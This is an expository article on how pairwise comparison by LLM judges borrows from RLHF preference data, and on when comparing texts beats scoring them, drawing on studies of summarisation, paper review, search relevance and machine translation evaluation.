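# Judging text by pairwise comparison: what LLM evaluation takes from RLHF preference data

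## How RLHF uses preference pairs, and what an evaluator borrows

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's choices between outputs. A person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and train the model to produce the kind of answers people pick. The method became famous with ChatGPT, and developers of language models still use it.

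Since about 2023, researchers have also used the same question to find out which of several models writes best. They show two texts to another language model, ask which is better, and combine many of these verdicts into a ranking. A language model in this role is called an LLM judge ("LLM" stands for large language model), and asking it to choose between two texts is called pairwise comparison. Developers who use RLHF compare texts to change a model, whereas evaluators compare them to report how good it is. How much of RLHF practice applies to evaluation depends on which parts the evaluator borrows.

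### From choices to a trained model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used RLHF for a narrow task, writing short summaries of Reddit posts. They first gathered summaries of each post from several sources, including the current model and the person who wrote the post. They then sent the summaries in pairs to hired labellers, who picked the better one. A preference pair consists of two texts that answer the same prompt and a label for the preferred one. The team published 64,832 of these pairs.

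They used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number for a post and a summary. Training raises the number for summaries that labellers chose and lowers it for those they rejected. The trained model can then score summaries that no labeller has seen.

In the last step, the summarising model wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the summarising model to make high-scoring summaries more likely. The researchers subtracted a penalty when the model drifted far from its starting point, partly to keep its output similar to the text they had trained the reward model on. The resulting model had 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and people preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only to imitate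 human summaries, reached 43%.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the procedure from summaries to many kinds of request and produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. To save time, they had labellers rank between four and nine outputs at once. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine outputs give 36, but these pairs overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one pool, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, matching its training pairs at the expense of new ones. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented this. An evaluator who compares nine texts in pairs has the same overlap, and should not count the 36 verdicts as 36 independent pieces of evidence.

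*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one part of a longer training procedure, which also includes supervised training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Preference pairs are used mostly for style and other qualities that people recognise but find hard to quantify. Evaluators use LLM judges in much the same cases, when no program can check the answer.

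### Why the designers asked for comparisons

The case for comparing goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used simulated robots and Atari games rather than text. Labellers watched pairs of one-to-two-second clips and chose the one that showed better behaviour, called them equally good, or said they could not tell. A typical answer took three to five seconds. With 900 answers, collected in less than an hour, the team taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a scoring rule.

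They asked for comparisons mainly because they found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. They reported this from experience and did not measure it. They did test whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from scores when both are free of human error, by replacing the labellers with a program that knew the true reward. On the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the true rewards varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On the Atari games, where the team had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither format was consistently better.

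Only the first of these reasons can apply to an evaluator who uses an LLM judge, since such an evaluator trains no reward model. Whether it does apply depends on whether language models have the same difficulty with scores that people do, which is an empirical question. Stiennon and colleagues discussed their choice of comparisons over ratings only in a footnote citing other research. They also had people rate summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, because a preference does not show what was wrong with the losing text. The InstructGPT team likewise collected overall ratings on a seven-point scale, although its main measure was the share of comparisons that each model won against a fixed baseline.

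People often disagree even when they only have to compare two texts. In the InstructGPT project, two labellers gave the same answer about 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In the summarisation project, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time and with their labellers 77%. The noise in these comparisons carries over to reward models trained on them. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups in the training data. It is therefore unreasonable to expect an LLM judge to match human choices 90% of the time on such material, because people don't agree with one another that often.

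### From choices to scores

A choice between two texts is not yet a number. RLHF developers get from one to the other with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a strength, s, and makes the chance that one item beats another depend only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

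Equal strengths give a chance of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, as Christiano and colleagues point out. The gap between two players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of how often the stronger one wins.

In a reward model the strengths are the scores that the network computes from the texts. Its training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the labeller's actual choice:

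loss = −log P(chosen text beats rejected text)

Suppose the reward model gives text A a score of 1.5 and text B a score of 0.5. The formula then predicts that a labeller will choose A with probability 0.73. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training adjusts the scores more strongly, narrowing the gap between them. Now suppose 100 people judge the pair and 73 choose A. The average loss is 0.58 with a gap of 1, 0.67 with a gap of 2, and 0.69 with no gap. The best-fitting gap is therefore close to 1, and its size reflects how much people disagree about the pair.

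The formula contains only the difference sA − sB. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same probability and the same loss as 1.5 and 0.5, so developers have to choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with answers that their labellers had written. The zero point can also differ between prompts. Both texts in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so one could add 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt and subtract 3 from the score of every answer to another without changing the loss. The data therefore give no basis for concluding that an answer with a score of 2 on a cooking question is better than an answer with a score of 1 on a legal one.

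The main limit of pairwise comparison for an evaluator is that it can show that system A is ahead of system B, and by how much, but not whether either is good enough to use. One candidate still comes first even if all of them are poor. The evaluator can supply a reference point, for example by including a text of known quality in the comparison. The human-written summaries served this purpose.

The formula also rests on assumptions about where disagreement comes from. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state them in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*: each answer has a fixed true value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between two such biases follows the bell-shaped logistic distribution. Using a normal distribution instead gives a similar model that dates back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. A single LLM judge is not a crowd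 of annotators with different tastes, so this justification does not directly apply to it. When whole systems are being ranked, the formula can be justified by variation across prompts, because a system that is better on average still loses on some of them, just as the better football team loses some matches.

### A language model in the labeller's place

Language models were labelling preference pairs for training before they became common as evaluators. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic gave a model a conversation, two possible responses marked (A) and (B), and a principle, such as choosing the less harmful response. They used the probability the model assigned to each letter as the label. They produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way and mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness. They then trained a reward model, and then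 the assistant, as in RLHF.

Many researchers still copy or adapt the evaluation prompt from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories from writing to mathematics. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put one question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer; it gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month. Human votes were slow and expensive to collect, so the team tried GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as a substitute. They reasoned in part that such models had often been trained with RLHF and so already leaned towards what people prefer. On that view, an evaluator who uses an LLM judge draws indirectly on human preference data, even if the evaluation uses no human labels.

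Zheng and colleagues' pairwise prompt contains the user's question and the answers of "Assistant A" and "Assistant B". They instruct the judge to compare the answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. The judge first writes a short explanation, then gives its verdict as A, B, or C for a tie. They list combining all six qualities into a single verdict as a limitation of their study.

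Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of the MT-Bench votes, and the experts agreed with one another on 81%. These figures did much to make LLM judges acceptable. But with ties included, and GPT-4's contradictory verdicts counted as ties, agreement was 66%, against 63% between experts. The six models tested also differed widely in strength. Agreement ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for those far apart, so the average overstates how reliably GPT-4 would agree with experts when comparing two models of similar strength.

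*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) distinguishes pairwise comparison from two other formats for an LLM judge. In direct scoring, which many papers call pointwise judging, the judge scores one text on a fixed scale. MT-Bench also has a prompt for this, with a scale from 1 to 10. In listwise judging, the judge ranks several texts at once, much as the InstructGPT labellers did. All three formats are in current use. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) combines datasets that have human scores for single outputs, datasets that have preferences between two outputs, and one dataset that has human rankings of several.

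The choice of method depends on the purpose. A teacher marking a student's proof against a reference answer, the task in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), needs a grade with partial credit, and knowing that one proof beats another would help little. Search engineers have more methods to choose from. In *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) test pairwise preferences alongside yes-or-no labels, graded labels and checks for particular pieces of information. They also cite a case in which a language model labelled 3,063 documents perfectly relevant across three years of search data, where people had labelled 2,429. Pairwise comparison can avoid this problem, because a judge that is too generous with its labels can still put the documents in the right order.

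Reward models and LLM judges both turn texts into verdicts, and Lambert's chapter on reward models covers LLM judges under the name generative reward modelling. But a reward model scores each text separately, as *JudgeBench* (2024) notes, and the higher score wins. Its verdicts therefore cannot depend on which text came first, and they cannot form a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A judge that reads both texts in one prompt does not guarantee either property. However, it can compare the texts directly, and a researcher can change its criterion by rewriting a sentence.

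### Three ways to borrow

At a minimum, an evaluator borrows only the question format, without using a reward model or human labels. The evaluator asks an LLM judge which of two texts is better and reports the win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins, with a tie counting as half. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Human Judgement*, say RLHF's preference data inspired a ranking method of this type.

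An evaluator can also borrow the statistical model and fit Bradley–Terry strengths to the verdicts. The formula is the same as in a reward model, but the strengths are easier to estimate. Sun and colleagues illustrate the difference with Chatbot Arena, where 130 models were compared 1.7 million times, an average of more than 26,000 comparisons per model. In RLHF, a given answer typically appears in a single comparison, which provides almost no evidence of its strength, so a reward model has to generalise from the wording of one text to another. Arena strengths do not rely on such generalisation, so an evaluator cannot use them to rate a model that has not yet been compared.

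The third option is to borrow the human data and train the judge on people's choices or ratings. *FairJudge* (2026) lists several models trained or adapted specifically for judging, including PandaLM, JudgeLM and Prometheus, although the training labels for such models can come from other language models as well as from people. Only this option gives the evaluator direct evidence of what people prefer. With the other two, the link to human preference depends on what the judge learned in its own training, and the evaluator has to check that link separately.

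| In RLHF | In an evaluation | What the evaluator borrows |
|---|---|---|
| Human labeller | LLM judge | The question format. One model stands in for a group of people, and their disagreements drop out of the data. |
| Preference pair | Judge verdict on two texts | The question format, or the human data if the evaluator reuses people's labels. |
| Reward model, which can score new texts | Fitted ranking, which covers only the items in the comparison | The statistical model. |
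| Training signal that changes the model | Reported result, such as a win rate or a rank | Nothing. The verdicts inform a reader and leave the model as it was. |

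## Choosing between comparing texts and scoring them

An evaluator who uses an LLM judge must first choose between direct scoring and pairwise comparison. In several published tests, judges ranked texts better when they compared them, but in others scoring worked just as well and cost less. Comparison also provides no fixed standard of quality. Machine translation researchers faced the same choice with human judges long before LLM judges existed. They moved from scores to comparisons and later back to scores.

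### The case for comparing

Liu and colleagues argued in detail for comparing texts when they introduced PAIRS (Pairwise-preference Search), which ranks texts by asking a judge about selected pairs. They started from the known problem that LLM judges spread their scores differently from people. For example, a judge might give a 4 to almost every text where people use the whole scale.

This could happen for two reasons. The judge may lean towards certain scores whatever it reads, like a lenient teacher. Or it may have a different idea from people of what a text worth a 4 looks like. Liu and colleagues separated the two with Bayes' rule:

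P(score | text) ∝ P(text | score) × P(score)

The left side is the probability that the judge gives a certain score to a certain text. P(score), the prior, is how often the judge gives that score across all texts. P(text | score) describes which texts the judge associates with each score, and Liu and colleagues treat it as the judge's standard of quality.

If the prior were the only thing wrong, an evaluator could correct it with arithmetic. Suppose a judge gives a 4 to 60% of stories and a 3 to 10%, while people give each of these scores to 30%. For one story, the judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to a 4 and 0.2 to a 3. The correction multiplies each probability by people's rate for that score and divides it by the judge's rate. The 4 gets 0.8 × 0.3/0.6 = 0.4 and the 3 gets 0.2 × 0.3/0.1 = 0.6, so a 3 becomes more likely than a 4.

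Liu and colleagues applied this correction to coherence ratings in two datasets, HANNA (1,056 short stories) and SummEval (100 source texts with 16 summaries each). They used the human ratings themselves to calculate how often people gave each score, so the correction had good information. The mean absolute error, or average distance from people's scores, fell from 1.62 to 1.16 on HANNA but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on SummEval. They concluded that the judge's main fault was its standard, not its prior.

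That conclusion fits SummEval better than HANNA, where the correction removed more than a quarter of the error. Some of the remaining error may also have causes other than a different standard, because human ratings are noisy and the correction has little effect on a judge that puts nearly all its probability on one score. Even if the standard is at fault, the same judge may not use a better one when it compares texts. Liu and colleagues hypothesized that it does, and then tested this.

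They also pointed out that a judge's prior is easier to correct when the judge compares texts than when it scores them. To correct a scoring judge's prior, an evaluator needs to know how people distribute their scores. With comparisons, the evaluator knows the right prior in advance, because the first text should win half the time if the evaluator shuffles the order.

### How much comparing helped

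The tests used four judges, all now several generations old. They also added a third dataset, News Room, which has seven summaries of each of 60 source texts. Liu and colleagues used Spearman's rho to measure how well each judge's ordering matched the human one. Rho is a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. In the table below, the first number in each cell is for direct scoring and the second is for PAIRS.

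| Dataset and criterion | Llama-2 7B | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Room, coherence | 0.02 → 0.43 | 0.32 → 0.55 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.55 → 0.64 |
| News Room, fluency | 0.01 → 0.28 | 0.26 → 0.48 | 0.50 → 0.49 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| SummEval, coherence | 0.12 → 0.17 | 0.23 → 0.28 | 0.32 → 0.42 | 0.44 → 0.53 |
| SummEval, consistency | 0.18 → 0.31 | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.49 → 0.45 | 0.46 → 0.47 |
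| HANNA, coherence | 0.25 → 0.29 | 0.30 → 0.29 | 0.22 → 0.38 | 0.35 → 0.44 |
| HANNA, complexity | 0.33 → 0.17 | 0.37 → 0.31 | 0.37 → 0.47 | 0.38 → 0.49 |

GPT-4-turbo did at least as well by comparing texts as by scoring them on all 11 combinations of dataset and criterion, and its average correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.53. In the most striking result, Llama-2's coherence scores for News Room summaries had almost no relation to people's scores, but its comparisons of the same summaries had a correlation of 0.43 with them. The model evidently had some information about quality that its scores did not reflect.

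Comparing did worse than scoring on SummEval's consistency criterion, lowering the correlation for both Mistral and GPT-3.5-turbo. Human raters had given 86.7% of these summaries the top score. If the top scores were spread evenly, about three-quarters of all pairs would consist of two top-scoring summaries (0.867² = 0.75). A comparing judge has to pick a winner in each of these pairs even though the raters scored both summaries the same, whereas a scoring judge can give both a 5.

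The two small models also gained little on HANNA, and Llama-2's correlation for complexity fell by half. Liu and colleagues suggest that a prompt containing two whole stories was too hard for these models to follow, or that the stories' length biased their comparisons.

These results have two limitations. First, comparing used many more calls to the judge than scoring. On HANNA, even a version of the search that uses fewer comparisons needed 7,571 with Mistral, while scoring takes one call per story, or 1,056 in total. A fair test would give both formats the same number of calls. Second, the test of the prior measured how far the judge's scores were from people's, but the test of comparing measured only whether the texts came out in the right order. Comparing avoids giving scores at all, so the results don't show that it corrects badly placed scores.

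### The analogy with RLHF

RLHF inspired Liu and colleagues' method. They also argue that asking recent models for preferences could bring the models' evaluations closer to human judgement, because developers train these models on preference pairs.

This inference is weak because in RLHF people compare the texts and the reward model learns from their choices. The assistant only learns to write answers that score well, and it never has to judge which of two texts is better during this training.

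Zheng and colleagues also make a weaker, more plausible argument that a model trained with RLHF may have learned something about what people like. That knowledge should help a judge both score and compare texts, so it is no reason to choose one format over the other.

The measured correlations do not depend on the analogy. Comparing may have helped GPT-4-turbo simply because it could judge one text against another without having to decide what a score of 3 or 4 means.

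### Preferences and ratings as training data

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia tested whether preferences carry more information about what people want than ratings do, as the history of RLHF might suggest. Earlier datasets had used one format or the other, so any difference between reward models trained on them could have come from the prompts or the quality of the labelling rather than the format. Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of label for the same prompts and responses. Annotators first rated each of two responses on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose the better response and marked it as slightly better, better or much better.

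The team trained reward models from the same starting model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that check whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. A model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0 and the best model trained from scratch on preferences scored 92.7, so the format made almost no difference.

That near-equality required the annotators' judgements of how much better the winner was. Training with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, which doesn't use those judgements, gave a score of 91.5. The best preference-trained version multiplied each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference, so pairs with a clear winner had more influence. An evaluator can also ask a judge how much better one text is than the other, although this may not improve rankings as it improved training.

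Combining the two kinds of data worked best. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on ratings first and on preferences afterwards, it scored 93.7. Adding preferences may have helped because they record differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to capture. The difference between two ratings correlated strongly with the preference (0.90), but when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

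RewardBench only measures how well a model picks the better of two responses, so this experiment does not test whether the scores mean anything on their own. The experiment also excluded many difficult cases from the preference data: 10% of tasks because annotators disagreed too widely, and another 22% because their average preference was near zero.

Wang and colleagues also trained models to read both responses together and name the winner, as an LLM judge does. None of these scored above 90.0, so training on preference pairs does not guarantee that a model will judge best when it sees a pair. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which the researchers had not trained, scored 86.7 and 84.0 when they judged pairs this way. The researchers suspect that choosing between two responses is harder than scoring them separately because it implicitly involves scoring both and then comparing the scores.

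### Ordering texts and placing them on a scale

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a general preference for comparing. It separates a judge's ability to put texts in the right order from its ability to place them correctly on a scale, which evaluators often treat as one ability. In an invented example, four papers go to a conference that accepts papers with a score of 6 or more.

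| Paper | Reviewers' score | Judge's direct score | Comparisons won | Wins stretched to a 1–10 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 3 | 10 |

Both methods rank the papers correctly. But the direct scores are too high, so a threshold of 6 accepts all four papers, while the same threshold applied to the stretched wins correctly accepts only C and D. If the evaluator raises the threshold for direct scores to 8, the two methods make identical decisions.

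Now suppose the conference receives four strong papers, which reviewers score 7, 8, 9 and 10. The comparisons again produce zero, one, two and three wins, and stretching them again gives 1, 4, 7 and 10, so the conference would reject two good papers. Stretching the wins worked the first time only because the real scores happened to cover most of the scale.

Huang and Zhou found this pattern in real data. To cover the full range of reviewers' scores, they selected 232 papers submitted to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. The judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, read only titles and abstracts. It rated each paper from 1 to 10 and also made 1,160 comparisons between pairs of papers, which Huang and Zhou turned into Elo ratings.

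The two methods ordered the papers about equally well, with a Spearman's rho of 0.422 for direct scoring and 0.410 for Elo. But with a decision threshold of 6, Elo rejected 66.4% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while direct scoring rejected only 4.3%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.267 for Elo's decisions and 0.034 for direct scoring's.

Nearly all of the direct scores (97%) were between 6 and 8. All three reviewers of one paper, on mapping how a scientific field develops, had given it the lowest possible score of 1. GPT-4o-mini gave it a 7, calling the topic "relevant and timely" and saying the method seemed sound.

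Huang and Zhou then repeated the experiment on all 11,513 papers that had reviewers' scores. To examine decisions, they excluded withdrawn papers and set each method's threshold to reject 59.5% of the rest, the same share as the reviewers' scores rejected. Kappa for direct scoring rose from 0.004 to 0.112, above Elo's 0.079. The gap was small but larger than chance would readily explain. Direct scoring also needed only three calls per paper, compared with 12.5 for Elo.

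Elo's apparent advantage therefore came from where its scores fell. This was partly because the researchers had stretched the Elo ratings so that the lowest became 1 and the highest 10, as in the example, but had not stretched the direct scores.

They also ran the equal-budget test that the PAIRS results lack. On the 232 papers, Elo used five calls per paper and reached a rho of 0.410, while direct scoring averaged over five calls per paper reached 0.482. Averaging did not improve placement, however. At the fixed threshold of 6, kappa stayed at about 0.05 regardless of how many runs they averaged, because averaging generous scores does not make them stricter.

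These findings do not rule out that comparing can improve an ordering. The uncertainty in the difference on the 232 papers is wide enough to include a gain for Elo as large as GPT-4-turbo's average gain with PAIRS. Direct scoring had the higher correlation on the full set, at 0.204 against 0.142, but both correlations are low. Elo might also have done better if the comparisons had been turned into ratings differently. Results also differed between judges. Llama 3.3-70B did little better than chance in either format, while GPT-oss-120B reached 0.194 by scoring and 0.035 by comparing.

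The disagreement with Liu and colleagues may come partly from the kinds of text being judged. Two summaries of one article are easy to compare directly, whereas two abstracts on unrelated research questions have little in common. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because HANNA's stories come from 96 different prompts and comparing them still helped both GPT models.

It is best to test formats on the decision they will be used for. None of Huang and Zhou's methods was good enough to accept or reject papers without human oversight. On the full set, rejecting every paper would have matched the reviewers' scores at least as often as any of the methods did.

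### What machine-translation researchers did

Researchers have faced the same choice for longer in human evaluation of machine translation, which centres on WMT, an annual competition between research groups' translation systems. In 2006, WMT judges rated translations on five-point scales for fluency and for adequacy (how much of the original's content survived). Ranking then replaced these ratings and was the official method from 2008 to 2016, according to *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) reports that people had proved more consistent when ranking than when rating, both with one another and with their own earlier judgements.

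In the 2016 competition, annotators saw a source sentence, a reference translation and the outputs of up to five systems, which they ranked from best to worst (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016, *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)*). The organisers collected 32,499 rankings and derived 569,287 pairwise comparisons from them, counting systems with identical outputs separately. The annotators spent about 39 days in total on the task.

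In the same year the organisers tried direct assessment alongside the rankings, asking people to rate one translation at a time on a 100-point scale. Direct assessment became the official method in 2017, and one reason was that ranking many systems is expensive. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) explains that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. The change from the earlier five-point scale to a continuous one followed research into how consistently people used each.

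The change seems to have had little effect on how systems were ordered. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) cites a correlation above 0.9 between the results of the two methods. It nevertheless returned to ranking for its own experiment, which tested claims that machines had matched or overtaken human translators. Comparison is the natural way to test whether one translator is better than another. Evaluators saw a human translation beside the best machine translation and judged which was better.

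More recently, WMT has used detailed error annotation, in which professional translators mark each mistake and its severity, and the marks add up to a score. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of showing translators two translations at once. The same translators did three tasks: marking errors in one translation, marking errors in two translations side by side, and choosing the better of two without marking errors.

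Asking annotators only to choose the better of two translations did little to improve agreement over marking errors in one translation at a time. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it rose from 0.22 to 0.24 for Chinese to English and stayed at about 0.24 for English to German. Marking errors in two translations side by side raised it to 0.25 and 0.36, respectively. Side-by-side marking was also much more consistent. When both Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, annotators marked it the same way in 68% of cases, compared with 27% when they saw one translation at a time. All three methods gave stable rankings of the systems, and choosing the better translation cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations.

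So the larger benefit for these translators came from seeing a second text while still assessing each one separately. An LLM judge can work similarly. In one of Huang and Zhou's other methods, GPT-4o-mini read five papers at once and scored each from 1 to 10. This spread the scores out, with 68% between 6 and 8 instead of 97%. The paper that had received a 7 on its own got 5, 4 and 5 in three random groupings. But the overall ordering did not improve (rho was 0.388), and papers earlier in the prompt tended to get higher scores.

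### Matching the format to the task

Comparing is most useful for detecting small differences between texts that answer the same request, such as when choosing between two versions of a prompt or checking whether a new model writes better summaries than the old one. On a coarse scale, both texts will often get the same score. Comparing is less suitable when many of the texts are equally good, as on SummEval's consistency criterion, unless the judge can declare a tie.

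Arabzadeh and Clarke used GPT-4o to judge how relevant documents were to search queries. When people had rated one document in the top category for a query and another as irrelevant to it, pairwise preferences put the two in the right order 91% of the time, compared with 79% for graded labels. Part of that gap comes from ties, which did not count as agreement and are more common when a scale has few grades.

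Yet the graded labels were better for ranking whole search systems. Arabzadeh and Clarke measured this with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs two rankings put in the same order. On three years of competition data, graded labels reached 0.920, 0.894 and 0.890, while preferences reached 0.911, 0.852 and 0.816. A system's result averages over many documents and queries, so fine distinctions between documents may matter less. The best method for judging pairs of documents is therefore not necessarily the best for ranking systems.

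With weaker judges, the choice is between inflated scores and unstable comparisons. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on similar search data. On a four-point scale, the models gave 45% to 67% of documents a higher label than people had. When the models compared two documents instead, 24% to 45% of their choices changed with the order of the documents. The choices that stayed the same were right 85% to 93% of the time. Comparison with such models therefore gives fairly trustworthy verdicts on some pairs but no usable verdict on many others.

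The choice between comparing and scoring also depends on the criterion. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages*, had Gemini models judge answers to questions about Romanian government documents. They checked the judges against native speakers' choices on 100 pairs for each criterion. For relevance to the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on 90% of pairs when it compared the answers and 83% when it scored them. For faithfulness, meaning whether the document supports what the answer asserts, agreement was 85% with comparison and 86% with scoring. It rose to 96% when the judge split each answer into separate claims and checked them one by one.

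A seven-point gap on only 100 pairs is not firm evidence, and it did not hold for every judge. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people slightly more often on relevance when it scored the Romanian answers than when it compared them. The faithfulness result is a more useful guide. If a judge can check a quality such as faithfulness one claim at a time, the evaluator may not need an overall impression from either comparison or scoring.

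Scoring is the better starting point when the evaluator has many texts to judge, has to judge them as they arrive, or needs to apply a cut-off. Each text needs only its own call, so a new text can be scored without judging the old ones again. Scores are also less likely than comparisons to be swayed by style. If the scores are too close together to separate the leading candidates, the evaluator can compare only those.

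### Deciding whether a text is good enough

Comparisons show only which text is preferred, so a new customer-service assistant can beat the old one 70% of the time and still give most customers wrong information about refunds. More comparisons would measure its lead more precisely but would not reveal these errors. Bojar and colleagues noted the same limitation in WMT's rankings, which could not be used to infer a system's absolute quality.

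Converting a ranking into scores still doesn't show how good the texts are in absolute terms. Liu and colleagues describe one way to convert them, which requires the evaluator to assume how the scores are distributed. If the evaluator assumes that 10% of texts should get a 1 and 20% a 2, the lowest-ranked 10% get a 1, the next 20% get a 2, and so on. The results look like ordinary ratings, but the assumption determines how many texts get each score, so a collection of excellent texts would receive the same mix of scores as a collection of terrible ones.

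Reward models trained only on preferences also have this weakness. One that Wang and colleagues trained gave RewardBench responses scores from −33.5 to about 2.7, none of which had a fixed meaning. Their model trained on ratings usually stayed within its 0-to-4 scale, where 0 meant an unhelpful response and 4 a perfectly helpful one. Developers can set a threshold on the rating model's scores to discard every training example below a certain quality, but with the preference model they can only keep the best of several answers to each prompt.

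An evaluator who prefers to compare texts can add a standard from outside the comparison. Wang and colleagues let annotators choose "Neither response is valid" when both responses were so bad that picking a winner was pointless, and a judge's prompt can offer the same option. If the evaluator instead compares each text with a reference text, the reference should be one that people have already found barely acceptable, so that a win means the text is acceptable. This works only if the reference suits the task and the judge can reliably tell texts slightly better than the reference from texts slightly worse.

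Direct scoring offers an absolute scale, but people still have to establish what its numbers mean. GPT-4o-mini gave a 7, its score for "accept", to a paper that every reviewer had given a 1. Huang and Zhou could correct the threshold because they knew what share of papers fell below the reviewers' cut-off. An evaluator who doesn't know this share has to collect human verdicts on a sample of texts and find the score that best separates the acceptable ones from the rest.

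## Asking a judge for one comparison

Suppose an evaluator has two summaries of the same news article and wants an LLM judge to pick the better one. The prompt has to state what "better" means, show the article and both summaries, and specify the form of the answer. Each of these choices can change the verdict, and so can the order of the two summaries.

### Writing the prompt

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) kept the six qualities in Zheng and colleagues' prompt and added a seventh, ethicality. Such a broad criterion suits a test of general helpfulness, but the verdict doesn't show which quality decided it. An evaluator who cares about coherence should ask the judge about coherence alone and define it.

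The wording of the prompt can matter even when the meaning stays the same. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models two equivalent prompts, one of which added step-by-step instructions. Each model judged each of ten pairs of texts 20 times with each prompt. The majority verdict changed with the prompt in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and pair. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the texts were close in quality, but the result is a good reason to settle the wording in advance and use it for every pair.

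The prompt should also hide who wrote the texts behind neutral labels such as A and B, because the judge may otherwise respond to a model's reputation. The judge may still recognize a familiar style, however. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers against GPT-4o's, and Yagubyan lists its possible preference for its own answers as a weakness of the design. Using a judge from a different developer than the candidates avoids the most obvious form of this problem.

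Finally, the judge must be able to tell where each text begins and ends. Wang, Zhang and Choi put the user's request first, then each answer between a start label and an end label. The labels are especially useful when the answers contain their own headings or quoted instructions.

### Allowing ties

If the judge must choose A or B, the evaluator cannot find out how many pairs were too close to call. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove this with a short argument. Let u be the true share of ties and q the share of forced choices that go to A. Then

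share that prefers A = (1 − u) × q

share that prefers B = (1 − u) × (1 − q)

Suppose 60% of the forced choices go to A. There could be no ties, with 60% preferring A and 40% preferring B, or half the verdicts could really be ties, with 30% preferring A and 20% preferring B. Collecting more forced choices would measure the 60% more precisely but wouldn't distinguish the two cases. In a simulation of 1,000 comparisons, Zhang and colleagues' estimate of the tie probability approached the true value when raters could call ties, but stayed about 0.1 too low when they had to pick a side.

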